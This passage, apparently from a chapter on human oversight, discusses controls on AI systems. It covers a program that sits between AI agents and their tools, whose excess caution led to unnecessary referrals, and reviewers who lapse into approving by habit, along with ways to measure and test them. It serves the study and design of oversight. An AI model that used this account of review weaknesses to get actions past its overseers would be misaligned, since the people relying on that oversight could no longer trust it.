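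A strict block could delay an urgent security repair that is needed overnight. The hospital could let two named people jointly approve an emergency release, with the approval expiring after 24 hours unless reviewers confirm it. Nobody should need approval to switch the software off.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built a program that applies the same principle to single actions by AI agents. It sits between an agent and its tools, so a refused action never runs. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it, and the program refers anything the rules do not cover to a person. In 60,000 artificial cases, it never wrongly allowed an action. That result is encouraging, but real requests are messier. On a separate set of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, the program was more cautious than the two people who judged the same cases. Unnecessary referrals add to the work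 of the people who handle them.

Responsibility for a system should rest with whoever has the power to stop it. Suppose a hospital makes its night manager responsible for keeping an AI system off the night shift, but the manager cannot change the system's settings. The hospital can then punish the manager if the system runs, but patients are no safer. The hospital should either give the manager control of the settings or make whoever already controls them responsible.

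### Approval by habit

A reviewer with too many proposals can stop examining them properly without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's teams submit 30 changes a week, each takes two hours to examine properly, and the only reviewer has 30 hours. Either the queue grows by 15 changes a week or the reviewer spends an hour on each. The teams will complain about the queue but are unlikely to complain about quick approvals.

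Experience then reinforces the habit. If 2% of changes have a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time but will let through all four faulty changes in a set of 200. A high rate of correct decisions is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is paying attention.

The approval rate can mislead in the same way. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer corrects a mistake in every database query before approving it. The record shows 100% approval, although every query would have gone wrong without the correction. Someone who relied on that figure might remove the reviewer. Jarmak recommends recording corrections and later failures alongside approvals. If rollbacks and approvals without corrections both rise, the reviewers have probably become less careful.

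An organisation can directly test how well reviewers catch faults by adding old versions with known faults to the review queue and blocking their release. It needs to plant a fair number of faults, because a reviewer who catches five out of ten might, over the long run, catch anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Research on how well human approval works is still limited. Jarmak cites Green's comparison of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people generally could not do the oversight required. Jarmak warns that this may not carry over to software, where a reviewer can inspect the exact change and run tests. The chapter identifies no strong study of this kind of approval, and Jarmak's own failures show that it can break down but not how often. In a laboratory study, 28 developers checked code more and repaired it better when they knew that a machine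 had written it, but the work took more mental effort. This hints that workload could affect review, since tired reviewers have less effort to give.

In the example of 30 changes a week, the company could give minor changes a shorter check. If 18 are minor and need ten minutes each, they would take three hours and the other 12 would take 24, which fits into the reviewer's 30 hours. Someone should still examine a few of the minor changes in full, in case teams have begun to describe large changes as small. The company can also stop treating silence as approval, so that a backlog delays releases instead of letting them through unreviewed. If the teams later submit 60 changes a week, the company will have to hire another reviewer or release less often.
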